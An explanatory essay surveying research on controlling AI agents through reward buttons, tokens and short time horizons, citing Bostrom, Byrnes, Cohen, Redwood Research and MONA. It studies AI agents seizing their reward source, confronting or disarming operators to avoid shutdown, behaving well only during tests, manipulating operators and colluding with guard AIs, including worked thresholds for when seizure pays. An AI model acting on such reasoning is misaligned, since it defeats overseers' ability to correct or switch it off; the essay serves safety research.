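| 99% | 0.1 percentage points | 3 |
| 90% | 1.1 percentage points | 6 |
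| 50% | 10 percentage points | 20 |
| 10% | 90 percentage points | 132 |

An operator who wants an agent to work for years in return for frequent tokens has to choose a row near the bottom of the table, where theft is unattractive to the agent only if it would very probably fail.

*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, an online comment, proposes a goal that fades more slowly. The AI would value having a tungsten cube on the desk of "Dario" (presumably Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic), with that value discounted by 21% a year. Half of the total value would come from the first three years, when the developer expects to be using the AI, and half from the rest of history. At that rate, a millionth would remain after about 60 years. Like the Play-Doh button, the cube does nothing, so developers could satisfy the AI without worrying about the effect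 on its training. The comment concedes that AIs will crave reward anyway, so it might be better to strengthen that craving than to add another. The slower fading also has the drawback shown in the table, because an AI that cares about the cube for the next few decades has more to gain by seizing the desk.

### Training the want instead of installing it

Nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen final goal, or a utility function with a chosen bound. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes makes this his main criticism of the passage. He says the passage is dated, because researchers now understand better how an AI's actual goals can differ from the ones its designers intended.

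He thinks tokens could still be used without the installed goal. The designer would make the reward function respond to a valid token, and the agent would come to want tokens the same way it comes to want button presses. He accepts that most of the failures Bostrom lists also apply to this version. He thinks tokens are only marginally better than a button on a wall, even if several people must agree to release one.

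The repair gives up the 99% schedule. A reward function could pay 0.99 for the first token, 0.0099 for the second and 0.000099 for the third, but the agent would soon have almost nothing to learn from. With equal payments, the next token far outweighs all later ones only if the agent discounts the future very steeply. If each token counts for 0.01 of the one before, the next token again carries 99% of all the value ahead. This version improves on Bostrom's in that the incentive doesn't run down, because the agent always measures value from the present. But an agent with so short a horizon would ignore any job that took longer than one payment period, including most of the jobs that make a powerful AI worth having.

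### If the AI might be in a simulation

Bostrom adds that an AI may be unable to rule out that it is living in a computer simulation, and that this could radically change its reasoning. Danaher's summary lists this point among the reasons to doubt the token scheme, but Bostrom's text presents it as something that might make incentive methods more workable than they first appear. Bostrom calls the effect "anthropic capture", in which the AI tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward, according to *Superintelligence 13*, the notes and comments of a 2014 reading group on the book.

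With steep discounting, a small doubt about whether it is in a simulation might be enough to keep the AI cooperating. Suppose again that the unreliable operator defaults 5% of the time and the AI's thefts fail 3% of the time. Suppose the AI also thinks it might be in a simulation whose makers reward cooperation as usual but would catch any theft and withhold the token. If it gives this a probability of a little over 3%, stealing is riskier than cooperating by more than the required 1.01 percentage points, so the AI cooperates.

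The calculation assumes that the simulators want the AI to serve its operators. One commenter in the reading group asked why the simulators would share human values at all. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises the same objection. A superintelligence might wonder about beings beyond the visible universe, but it would have no particular reason to think they cared what it did to people. It could just as easily imagine an alien who would be upset if it spared people.

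The essay also argues that a smart AI would recognise the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI and offers a plausible account of how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, it would see a billion trades made with human-level intelligence in response, which its operators couldn't fake. This is a good argument against trying to confuse an AI by training it in a series of small simulations. It is weaker against Bostrom's point, which allows for simulators much more powerful than the AI.

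The simulators most likely to want cooperation are the AI's own developers, who test it in artificial settings. An AI that suspected such a test would have a definite reason to leave the tokens alone. Unfortunately, a capable AI is also more likely to detect this kind of simulation than any other.

### Promises an AI could believe

More recent work examines Bostrom's worry about distrust much more closely, mostly for AIs whose goals nobody chose. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but can't yet take over. A developer might pay such an AI to admit it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, or report the security holes it knows about.

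The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend the money on anything harmless. It would have to rely more on the trustees than on the company, which partly addresses the fear that an operator will break its promise. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This helps with Bostrom's concern about judging results, since people may later be able to detect things that today's operator can't.

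However, Bostrom's AI puts 99% of the weight on the next payment, so money held back for years is worth almost nothing to it. Redwood Research expects escrow to suit AIs that don't discount the future heavily, and these are the ones with the most to gain from a successful theft. Redwood also suggests offering more to an AI that doubts the promise, though an implausibly large offer would arouse suspicion. A larger offer can work with an AI that values extra money, but as the arithmetic above shows, it can't do much for an AI already due 99% of its remaining utility.

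*Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with weaker AIs than the one Bostrom considers. His figures describe an AI that could defect and keep its next token 98% of the time, while the deals are for AIs with at most about a 1% chance of coming to control much of the future. According to the post, more powerful AIs that always want more would probably ignore the offer and try to take over. One commenter argues that the possibility of AIs with bounded utility makes the case for such deals extremely strong. Such an AI might accept a modest share of the future instead of gambling for all of it.

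*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes several reasons an AI might doubt a human promise. Its developers might have fed it false information about a deal that doesn't exist. They or their successors might break their word. They might also pay and later take the payment back. For example, if a developer puts money in a bank account and gives the AI the password, the AI has no legal standing to stop anyone from emptying the account. The post therefore favours quick, irreversible payments that the AI can check.

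By that standard, a secret number is a fairly good reward. The AI can check that it is valid when it arrives. No one else has any use for it, so an operator isn't tempted to save money by withholding it or to steal it back. As long as the numbers stay secret, no rival can outbid the operator by offering the AI more of them. But the AI can tell from a valid number only that the operator delivered this reward, not that the operator will deliver the next one or that the next one still exists. The inequality depends on the AI's beliefs about the next one.

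Those beliefs are hard to secure because developers have so much control over an AI's situation, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* also emphasises. For example, developers can give a model plausible false beliefs by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests that an AI good enough to do AI research would know how hard evidence is to fake, and could trust evidence if faking it would take more resources than honouring the deal. Its author thinks developers may have to stop some research on implanting beliefs to make such trust possible, but admits they may need the same methods for safety tests. The post also argues that an AI should set aside the possibility that it is completely deluded, because it couldn't improve its position in that case. That reasoning would weaken Bostrom's simulation point, except where the simulators respond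 to what the AI does.

Withholding a reward that takes no resources to provide also raises an ethical problem. *A taxonomy of barriers* discusses this problem for any AI that can be satisfied with very few resources, such as reward-seekers (AIs that choose actions because they expect them to score well in training). Developers may have a duty to satisfy such an AI unconditionally, which would leave them nothing to offer in exchange for good behaviour. Tokens are an extreme case, since they are worthless to everyone except the AI.

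Alex Mallen takes a middle position in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. He suggests that developers consider satisfying such preferences for as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, provided this doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. The operator would only have to notice dangerous conduct, not judge the quality of each piece of work. His central case is an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety research because it is also driven to score well. Once it had its score, it might turn to the research itself. This wouldn't work with Byrnes's agent, which has no other motives and would have no reason to produce anything if it got its button presses regardless.

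### Paying for goods that don't exist yet

All these schemes assume that people are strong enough to withhold the payment. The economist Henry Thompson looks for a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on this assumption. In one of the models in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), a superintelligent AI wants zinc that people produce, and it can steal whatever they have. It deals with them only once, so it doesn't care about its reputation and will take any surplus they produce. They therefore threaten to produce only enough for themselves, which would leave the AI little to steal.

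The AI can still get a large amount of zinc by paying for it in advance. Thompson assumes that a completed trade is worth $E_a$ to the AI and that ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere is worth $I_a$, which is less. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies the value of the trade by a discount factor $\beta$. It pays in advance if

$$\beta \ge \frac{I_a}{E_a}$$

For example, if the trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, the AI pays when $\beta$ is at least 0.8. People then keep their promise, because otherwise the AI will take what little they have. The stronger party can go first without trusting anyone because it can collect the debt by force. Thompson adapted the model from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

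The algebra is sound, but much depends on which choices the model allows. The AI can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't force them to produce. Thompson discusses slavery in his conclusion and expects a patient AI to keep its slaves healthy and productive. That may rule out extinction, but it is hardly cooperation. A button press, like his zinc, doesn't exist until somebody produces it, and Byrnes thinks a powerful enough agent might force people to press the button. Bostrom's tokens fit the model even less well, because the designers generate them before building the AI, which leaves an existing store that it could steal.

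The model also needs an AI patient enough to pay today for goods that arrive later, whereas Bostrom's design needs one that cares so much about its next token that a lifetime's supply can't tempt it. An AI that multiplied the value of the next period by 0.01 would never pay today for Thompson's zinc if it arrived later.

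## The view that long-horizon agents take over their reward and short-horizon agents do not

Tokens from a reward function restrain an agent only if it cares very little about the distant future. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans far ahead will probably try to take control of whatever delivers its reward, even if nobody made a mistake in choosing that reward. Cohen and Hutter had already designed an agent that should have no reason to do this, mainly because it doesn't care about anything that happens after a session ends.

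### The box and the camera

The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes the problem of judging the agent's work, so anything that still goes wrong must have another cause. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the computer gives the agent that number as its reward.

The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box and that its reward equals the number the camera captures. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is.

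The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 0.9, the first hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only so far as it affects the camera.

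With a reward button, the same test would be to get the button pressed for bad work, and the agent would find that the reward still arrives. Byrnes's agent learns this without an experiment, because his instructions let it watch the press before each reward. Cohen's agent has to work it out, but its belief is correct, because the computer does give the reward that the camera sees.

There are other hypotheses of the same kind, such as that reward equals the number travelling down the wire or the value in a certain memory cell. One interviewer asked whether an agent clever enough to take over the world wouldn't find it easier to change a line of its own code. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the operators would notice and shut the agent down. To get maximum reward for a long time, an agent would have to change the code and stop people from undoing the change.

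### What the argument assumes

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for information that will be useful later.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis (the number on the box).
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
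5. Its possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to control its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest over that power, if winning is possible.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what brings reward in the first few rounds of each game. He thinks many valuable jobs are like this, although a narrowly trained program may do a single job well without inferring where its reward comes from.

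The assumption about bias is the most contested. Cohen accepts that it fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and gives reward when it registers a win, so a rational program wouldn't bother to test the second. But an agent that has to understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of what it needs to represent the camera hypothesis.

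Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, denies that training normally gives an agent reward as its goal. Cohen thinks part of this dispute is about words. Where others would say a program just wants to win at chess, he would say it has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. They still disagree about how often training produces such a bias, and the thought experiment can't settle that.

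Designers might try to create the bias deliberately. An interviewer suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that this message also has to reach the computer, perhaps through a second button. The rival hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits all the evidence. Enough such tricks might make the rival hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like someone to investigate this.

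He has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible world models predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Some model will usually predict a disaster for a drastic new plan, so the agent avoids it. This agent can keep a long horizon, but it has to be pessimistic enough to count many world models as plausible.

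The last two assumptions limit the argument to very capable agents, and Cohen doubts that it applies to moderately advanced ones. If such an agent can't take over, any attempt to interfere with its reward will get it switched off, so it gets more reward by cooperating. His argument also predicts a cooperative period like the one Byrnes describes, which ends once the agent becomes strong enough to take over.

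Operators might use other AIs to guard the reward. Cohen argues that if the guards also maximise long-run reward, a more advanced agent can offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. The guards might still refuse if they didn't believe the offer, since an AI has reasons to doubt another AI's promises just as it has reasons to doubt an operator's. But the operator couldn't rely on the guards either, because whether they interfered would depend on how credible they found the agent's offer.

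### Taking the button and leaving people alone

One objection is that an agent that only wants its reward doesn't need much. It could take the button and a large battery, go somewhere remote, and leave everyone else alone. One interviewer suggested a similar scenario in which the agent seals itself in, holds sheets of paper in front of its camera, and stops people from interfering.

Cohen answered, "But what if a comet comes?" If a reward-maximising agent can raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will. Using energy does not lower the agent's reward unless a designer has added a penalty for it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers to the camera. They conclude that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth to build a fortress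 around the camera.

The reward in this example is bounded, since the camera can never show more than 1. But if the agent adds up its rewards without discounting, the total has no limit, so it always has a reason to keep reducing the risk of losing the button. Suppose it receives 1 a day and faces a risk $s$ each day of losing the button for good. It then expects about $1/s$ days of reward. Reducing the risk from one in a million to one in ten million raises this from a million days to ten million, and the next tenfold reduction multiplies it by ten again.

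With a discount factor of 0.999 a day, the agent's future can't be worth more than 1,000 days' reward. If its daily risk of losing the button is one in a million, its future is worth about 999.0. Cutting that risk to one in ten million raises the value to about 999.9, a gain of less than one day's reward. A maximiser would still take that gain if doing so had no downside, but fighting people for their energy might have one. If the fight carried more than about a 0.09% chance of losing the button, the agent would do better not to start it.

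Cohen reasons similarly elsewhere in the interview. He says an agent almost certain of maximum reward would hesitate to take apart its own computer, because something new might go wrong. The same caution might stop it from attacking people who posed no threat to it.

So the claim that guarding has no natural stopping point holds for an agent that doesn't discount, and for a discounting agent only while further protection carries almost no risk. Approximate planners may stop earlier. An agent like Byrnes's, which acts on ideas that seem good enough, might not notice a difference of one part in a thousand.

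The objection still fails, because people are among the greatest dangers the agent faces. For the discounting agent, reducing a daily risk of 1% to 0.1% raises the value of the future from 91 to 500, and operators who want their button back could easily account for most of that 1%. The agent therefore has a strong reason to deal with people long before it deals with comets. It might move out of their reach, as the objection supposes, but they could follow it or build a rival. It would leave them alone only if disarming them seemed riskier than ignoring them, which becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows.

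### A threshold for seizing the button

The effect of the horizon can be calculated for a simple agent that maximises discounted reward. While it cooperates, it gets a press in a fraction $q$ of the steps, and there is a chance $c$ at each step that the arrangement ends, for example because the operator switches it off. If it seizes the button, it gets a press at every step, with a smaller chance $s$ that this ends. An attempt requires $k$ steps of preparation without reward, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing. With discount factor $\gamma$, an attempt pays if its chance of success is greater than

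$$P^* = \frac{q}{\gamma^{k}}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma(1-s)}{1-\gamma(1-c)}$$

This is the value of cooperating divided by the value of an attempt that is certain to succeed. If the ratio is more than 1, the agent should never try.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the button is pressed half the time and the arrangement has a 1% risk of ending at each step. After a seizure, that risk falls to 0.1% per step, and preparing for the seizure takes 50 steps.

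| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of a certain seizure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.05 | never pays |
| 0.98 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 25.1 | 55 | 46% |
| 0.999 | 45.5 | 476 | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 49.5 | 905 | 5% |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.999 will try to seize the button if it has a one-in-ten chance of success, while the agent with 0.9 won't try even if success is certain. Making the agent more patient than this has little effect, and the threshold never falls below 5%, because a seized button lasts only about 1,000 steps on average. The threshold in the earlier example of an annual press was lower, about 0.23%, because the operator pressed the button so rarely and the agent needed no time to prepare.

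These figures assume that the operator can't end the arrangement while the agent prepares. If the 1% risk continues during that time, the agent has a 61% chance of reaching the attempt, and the threshold at 0.999 rises to about 16%.

Preparation time matters most for the impatient agent, which has a discount factor of 0.9. If it could seize the button at once, it would try if its chance of success were above 46%. A short horizon therefore protects the button only if seizing it takes a long time compared with that horizon. Building a robot army probably takes that long, but threatening the operator might take a single conversation.

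The operator can also raise the threshold without changing the agent's horizon. At a discount factor of 0.999, pressing the button at every step instead of half of them raises the threshold from 10% to 19%. Lowering the risk of the arrangement ending, from 1% to 0.1%, would alone raise it to 53%. Doing both makes an attempt pointless. But the operator could offer such a low risk only by almost giving up the option of switching the agent off.

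Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, publishes thresholds for a related model. The agent earns a fixed reward at each step, and people shut it down with probability $c$ per step. It can end that risk permanently by confronting them, which means giving up one step's reward and paying a cost $C$, measured here in steps of reward. Confronting pays if

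$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-c)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, the agent would give up as many as 48.75 steps of reward to remove the risk. If confronting requires giving up no reward, the agent is better off confronting at any discount factor above $(1-\sqrt{c})/(1-c)$, which is about 0.91 for the same risk. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is just below that threshold, so it cooperates in this model too.

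The algebra is correct, but the model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and the probability of success is the most important quantity when the button is guarded. The threshold of 0.91 also exists only because the agent loses one step's reward when it confronts people. Without that loss, any agent that cares at all about the future would confront them.

Saklakov also claims more than the model supports. One proposition is that almost any misaligned agent will eventually confront people, but the paper's own table includes short-sighted agents that do better by cooperating. Saklakov credits the theorem behind this proposition to one paper in one footnote and to a different paper in another. The formulas are a useful second worked example, but they aren't independent evidence about how real agents will behave.

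### A session that ends when the door opens

A low discount factor only reduces the value of later rewards, whereas the boxed agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) ignores all rewards after the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its total reward for the episode, which ends when the operator opens the door.

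The agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and after that it can no longer earn reward for that episode. Power in the outside world is therefore no use to it, even if it knows exactly how to get some. In the older idea of a boxed AI that talks to someone outside, by contrast, that person can act on the AI's behalf while it is still earning reward. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen adds that sensors could monitor for information leaks and end the episode early.

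Cohen says that an agent can care only about the next hour and still learn from all its earlier episodes. For example, if operators supply enough data about cancer, the agent could build a detailed model of the disease over many episodes and propose treatments in a later one.

It also learns from a second person, a mentor who takes over for entire episodes. The agent is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so, but this probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suspect, without proof, that it would do far better.

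The safety result also applies only eventually, so it does not cover the early episodes. An agent with the wrong world model might believe that events outside the room could raise its reward during the episode, and it would then have a reason to influence them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that the agent comes to believe correctly that outside events cannot do this, given a formal assumption that they test empirically. The design limits how much information its world models can store, presumably because a model that tracks the outside world has more to store.

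Nobody could build this agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable", but they hope designers can transfer its main features to practical systems.

Cohen says he finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world within an hour, but if a clock ends the episode, the agent might be able to break the clock. If that takes an hour and a half, an agent that cares only about the next hour is safe, while one that cares about the next two hours might break the clock and gain all the time it wants. The safe length of an episode therefore depends on how quickly the agent could prolong it.

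The agent may also manipulate the operator during the episode, since the operator enters the rewards. Cohen concedes that an agent rewarded for saying true things might convince the operator that false things are true. He calls this bad but not a disaster, because the damage is limited to one person's mind and the agent has no incentive to influence what that person does after leaving.

That seems right about deliberate takeover. But the arrangement is useful only because the operator leaves the room and acts on what the agent said. A treatment proposal the agent shaped to impress one tired person could still harm patients, even though the agent had no wish to. Cohen answers that people can keep adjusting a system that doesn't threaten their existence until its answers improve. This works for mistakes people can recognise afterwards.

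Byrnes's billion-dollar offer and the sealed room each lack the other's main protection. The offer relies on a year of checks before the button is pressed, which makes it harder for an agent to earn a press with bad work, but it works only on an agent patient enough to have a use for power. The sealed room's short episode removes that use for power, but it also rules out the year of checks, so the operator must judge the work before anyone outside has checked it.

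### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, tries to recover some of the lost usefulness. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

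An early action can therefore get credit for a trick that produces reward many steps later. MONA removes the later rewards from that credit and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future.

For example, suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Ordinary training can teach it to write very easy tests, because the reward in the second step also strengthens the choices in the first. Under MONA, the first step is rewarded only by the overseer's approval of the tests, so making them too easy earns no extra reward. The researchers tested this setting and two others. In one, a model that assessed loan applications could pass hidden information to its own later step. In the other, an agent in a grid world could block a camera and then collect extra reward. Ordinary training produced these multi-step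 tricks, and MONA avoided them.

These are small tests in which the designers knew how the agent could cheat. The overseer also has to understand why a good action is good, which is why Silver and Sutton prefer rewards based on results. And MONA doesn't stop the agent from winning undeserved approval in a single step. With a reward button, the agent would gain nothing from a long plot against the operator, but it might still earn a reward by saying something persuasive.

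### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

All these designs depend on developers choosing to use them. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include humans. They note that few organisations are trying to build such agents, so those organisations might be persuaded to do something safer. They also warn armed forces against expecting to use such an agent as a weapon, since a weapon has to be directable as well as destructive.

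Cohen developed the proposal in *Science* in 2024, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. They argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because tests can't establish whether such an agent is safe. The agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is over, or fail to recognise it and do real damage during the test.

This fits the reward-button case, where a patient agent would behave well as long as its chance of success was below the threshold. But the proposal would exclude agents from many of the most valuable jobs, which take months, and it could rule out the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build. Cohen would prefer that developers avoid reinforcement learning for advanced agents and only train them to imitate people. He argues that an accurate imitator wouldn't take over the world, because no human ever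 has.

### Reward-seekers as a safer kind of misaligned AI

If developers can't get an AI to want what they want, they might still prefer one that wants only a high score on its current task. Alex Mallen examines this possibility in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, comparing such reward-seekers with schemers, which do well in training only because this helps them reach some long-term goal. He defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so one episode could include several conversations.

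A reward-seeker of this kind can gain from a takeover only if the takeover happens before the reward arrives. If the AI gets its reward after building one training environment, it probably has too few actions available to take over. If it thinks of its entire deployment as one long episode, a takeover becomes much more plausible. The risk therefore depends on how long the AI believes the episode is, which developers may not know.

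Mallen also thinks a reward-seeker would be easier to notice than a schemer. Developers could offer it full control of its own training process in an isolated container and tell it honestly that this is a test. It would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then refuse to deploy it. A schemer would be more likely to refuse the offer and protect its future influence. Mallen says some current models show signs of related motives.

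The test works only if the AI believes the offer. It might reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away before it collects anything. Developers can build a reputation for honesty, but if they train against the results of these tests, the AI may learn not to believe their offers.

Mallen also describes AIs with an even shorter horizon, which care only about the return on their current action. Taking over the world with one action would be nearly impossible. He suggests that MONA could encourage this motive, although it might produce a mixture of other drives instead. Developers could then turn off the approval term for real work and let every action share the final reward. In ordinary cases the actions would cooperate as before, because each would do best by helping to raise that reward.

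The protection depends on the AI caring, at each action, only about the reward for that action. Helping with a takeover early on would then benefit it only if the AI later controlled the reward and chose to reward the earlier action. Mallen doesn't take much comfort from this, because rewarding earlier actions would take very few resources by then, so even slight concern for them would be enough. AIs in separate episodes could cooperate for the same reason. One that expected a future AI to take over and reward its helpers might work for the takeover now, even though its own episode would end long before. Bostrom hoped that an AI might behave well in case a simulator was watching, but here the imagined rewarder would favor a takeover.

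Simple motives other than reward can also lead to good performance in training. An AI might want to be deployed, regardless of reward. Mallen calls such an AI an influence-seeker, and it would refuse the developers' offer for the same reason a schemer would. If developers train away the AIs that grab their reward when offered it, they could favour this motive, since the AIs that remain are the ones that hid what they wanted. An influence-seeker is harder for an operator with a button to deal with than an agent that wants the press. It will give up any number of presses to stay in use, and once it has enough power, nobody can remove it.

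A short horizon may not last either. If an AI mostly wants reward now but also cares slightly about the distant future, Mallen expects the long-term goal to have an advantage when the AI reflects on its values. A long-term goal gives an AI a reason to make sure its future self keeps that goal, while wanting only current reward does not. Once deployed, an AI that seeks influence has most of what it wants for the near future, so a small concern for later influence may begin to determine its actions.

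## Does training make the agent want the press, the signal or the task?

The horizon determines how far ahead an agent plans, but not what it wants. Suppose an operator presses the reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot might come to want a clean room, more presses, or a reward signal of 1 in the computer's memory. A robot that wants presses or a high signal has an obvious reason to take over the button, while one that wants a clean room does not.

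Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the robot would come to care about the trash. A commenter on Byrnes's posts, cousin_it, thinks a smart enough agent will care about the wire behind the button instead of the button itself. Byrnes expects the agent to want whatever visible event reliably comes just before the reward, which is the press if the agent can see it.

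### Turner's trash-collecting robot

Turner calls reward a "cognition-updater" because it strengthens whatever computations in a neural network led to the recent actions. While the robot puts trash in the bin, its network is probably processing the trash, the bin and the gripper, so a press of the button strengthens those computations.

Suppose the robot then learns how the button works and can predict that pressing it now would make the robot press it again in future. Turner asks why the robot would want that. Training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not thoughts about getting reward, so the prediction gives it no reason to press the button. A robot that looked further ahead would see that pressing the button might turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves trash on the floor, so it would stay away from the button.

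Turner points out that if reward had to become a learner's goal, people's learning algorithms could force them to become drug addicts. He accepts that a robot might hit the button by chance early in training and would then be more likely to hit it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee how a press would affect the robot itself. On this view, the locked room also prevents button presses from changing the robot's values.

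Turner wrote that trained agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal", a claim that *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes and partly endorses. His wording allows for an agent that cares about reward a little, or as a means to something else. Other readers thought even this claim went too far. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a well-known writer on AI, considers reward the target of a broad range of learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question.

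Byrnes considers his view compatible with Turner's. Turner denies that every agent will want the button pressed, and Byrnes explains how to build one that does. Their examples also differ in timing. Turner's operator presses the button as soon as the trash is in the bin, while the robot is still thinking about the trash. Byrnes's operator may press it a year after the work, while the agent watches. By then the work is so far in the past that the agent's learning process attributes the reward to the press instead.

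Byrnes and Turner also have different learners in mind. Byrnes thinks Turner was mostly considering model-free methods such as PPO, which don't plan. Byrnes's agent does plan, so it can do its tasks as a means to something else, as a person climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb.

### The button or the wire

cousin_it asked whether an agent would really care about the button and ignore the wire if it already knew that buttons are usually connected to wires. Byrnes replied that he assumes it knows this perfectly well, and even has a drawer of similar buttons in its basement for its own projects. cousin_it still found the plan delicate. A dim agent would enjoy videos of the button being pressed, a smarter one would want the real button pressed, and one slightly smarter again would want the signal in the wire.

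An agent that keeps learning would lose interest in the videos, as it would in buttons that bring no reward. The wire is a harder case because shorting it would bring reward. Byrnes answers that the agent has to decide to short the wire before it gets that reward, using a value function that has only learned about presses. The agent might think of shorting the wire as destroying the best thing in the world and brainwashing itself into not caring. He says this is a preference, not a false belief, so greater intelligence wouldn't correct it.

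The earlier example, in which the sight of the operator pressing the button reached a value of 0.875 after three presses, can show what the dispute depends on. Suppose that the agent also pictures the signal going high at each press, and that learning divides the credit equally, so the press and the signal are worth about 0.44 each. Shorting the wire produces only the signal, so with a 95% chance of success it scores 0.42. Writing the app has a 90% chance of earning a press, which produces both, so it scores 0.79. The agent therefore writes the app, but it would short the wire instead if the chance of a press fell below about 48%.

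If the agent ever shorts the wire, it gets a reward of 1 without a press. All the credit goes to the signal, whose value rises from 0.44 to 0.72, halfway to 1. At the next ordinary press the agent predicts about 1.16 and gets 1, so the press and the signal both lose a little value. If the agent keeps getting reward both ways, the signal's value approaches 1 and the press's value approaches 0, because the signal alone is enough to predict every reward.

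Byrnes's view is therefore most plausible for an agent that doesn't think about the signal during a press and never gets one without the other. A camera makes the first condition more likely, since a press on screen is more vivid than a voltage in a wall. But an agent that does electrical work might picture the circuit at every press. With good hardware in a well-guarded room, the press and the signal always occur together. This keeps the agent from learning to prefer the signal, but it also means the operator can't tell by watching whether the agent already does.

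An agent can also plan without a learned value of this kind. Cohen's agent predicts reward directly and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. Once it has enough evidence that the wire sets the reward, it can seek control of the wire without any experience of it.

| How the agent chooses | When it learns that the wire sets the reward | After it gets reward from the wire once |
|---|---|---|
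| By habit, without planning | Nothing changes | It is more likely to do the same again |
| By a learned value function | Little changes, unless the signal already has value | It values the signal more |
| By predicted reward | It goes for the wire if it can | Its prediction is confirmed |

Real designs can mix these methods. MuZero, the game-playing program that resembles Byrnes's agents, adds the rewards it predicts for the next few steps to an estimate of the value of everything after them. But it also learns to predict rewards from experience, so its prediction of the reward from a wire it has never tried would be a guess.

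### How far the drug comparison goes

Byrnes thinks a smart agent could leave the wire alone mainly because he hopes he is smart himself, and he doesn't want to take addictive drugs. People refuse drugs whose effects they understand well, so understanding a reward isn't enough to make someone seek it.

However, human refusals of drugs are weak evidence about this agent. People who refuse a drug usually have something to lose, such as a job or a family. Byrnes's instructions remove the agent's rival drives, so its wish for presses would be its only reason to refuse the wire. That might be enough if the agent foresaw that the wire would end this wish.

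cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from the same example. On this account, people's attachment to the real world came from evolution, not from anything they learned in their own lifetimes, so an agent that learns only from its own reward will be drawn to the wire. cousin_it suggests doing much of the learning outside the agent and building in the result, as evolution did. Byrnes agrees that the wire would attract an agent that had tried it. He also thinks some reward function probably leads to good values, since some smart and ambitious people have them.

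So the disagreement is largely about whether anything would lead the agent to first try the wire. A person can avoid heroin for life by never buying any, but an agent that works near its own hardware for years might set the reward signal by accident and learn from it.

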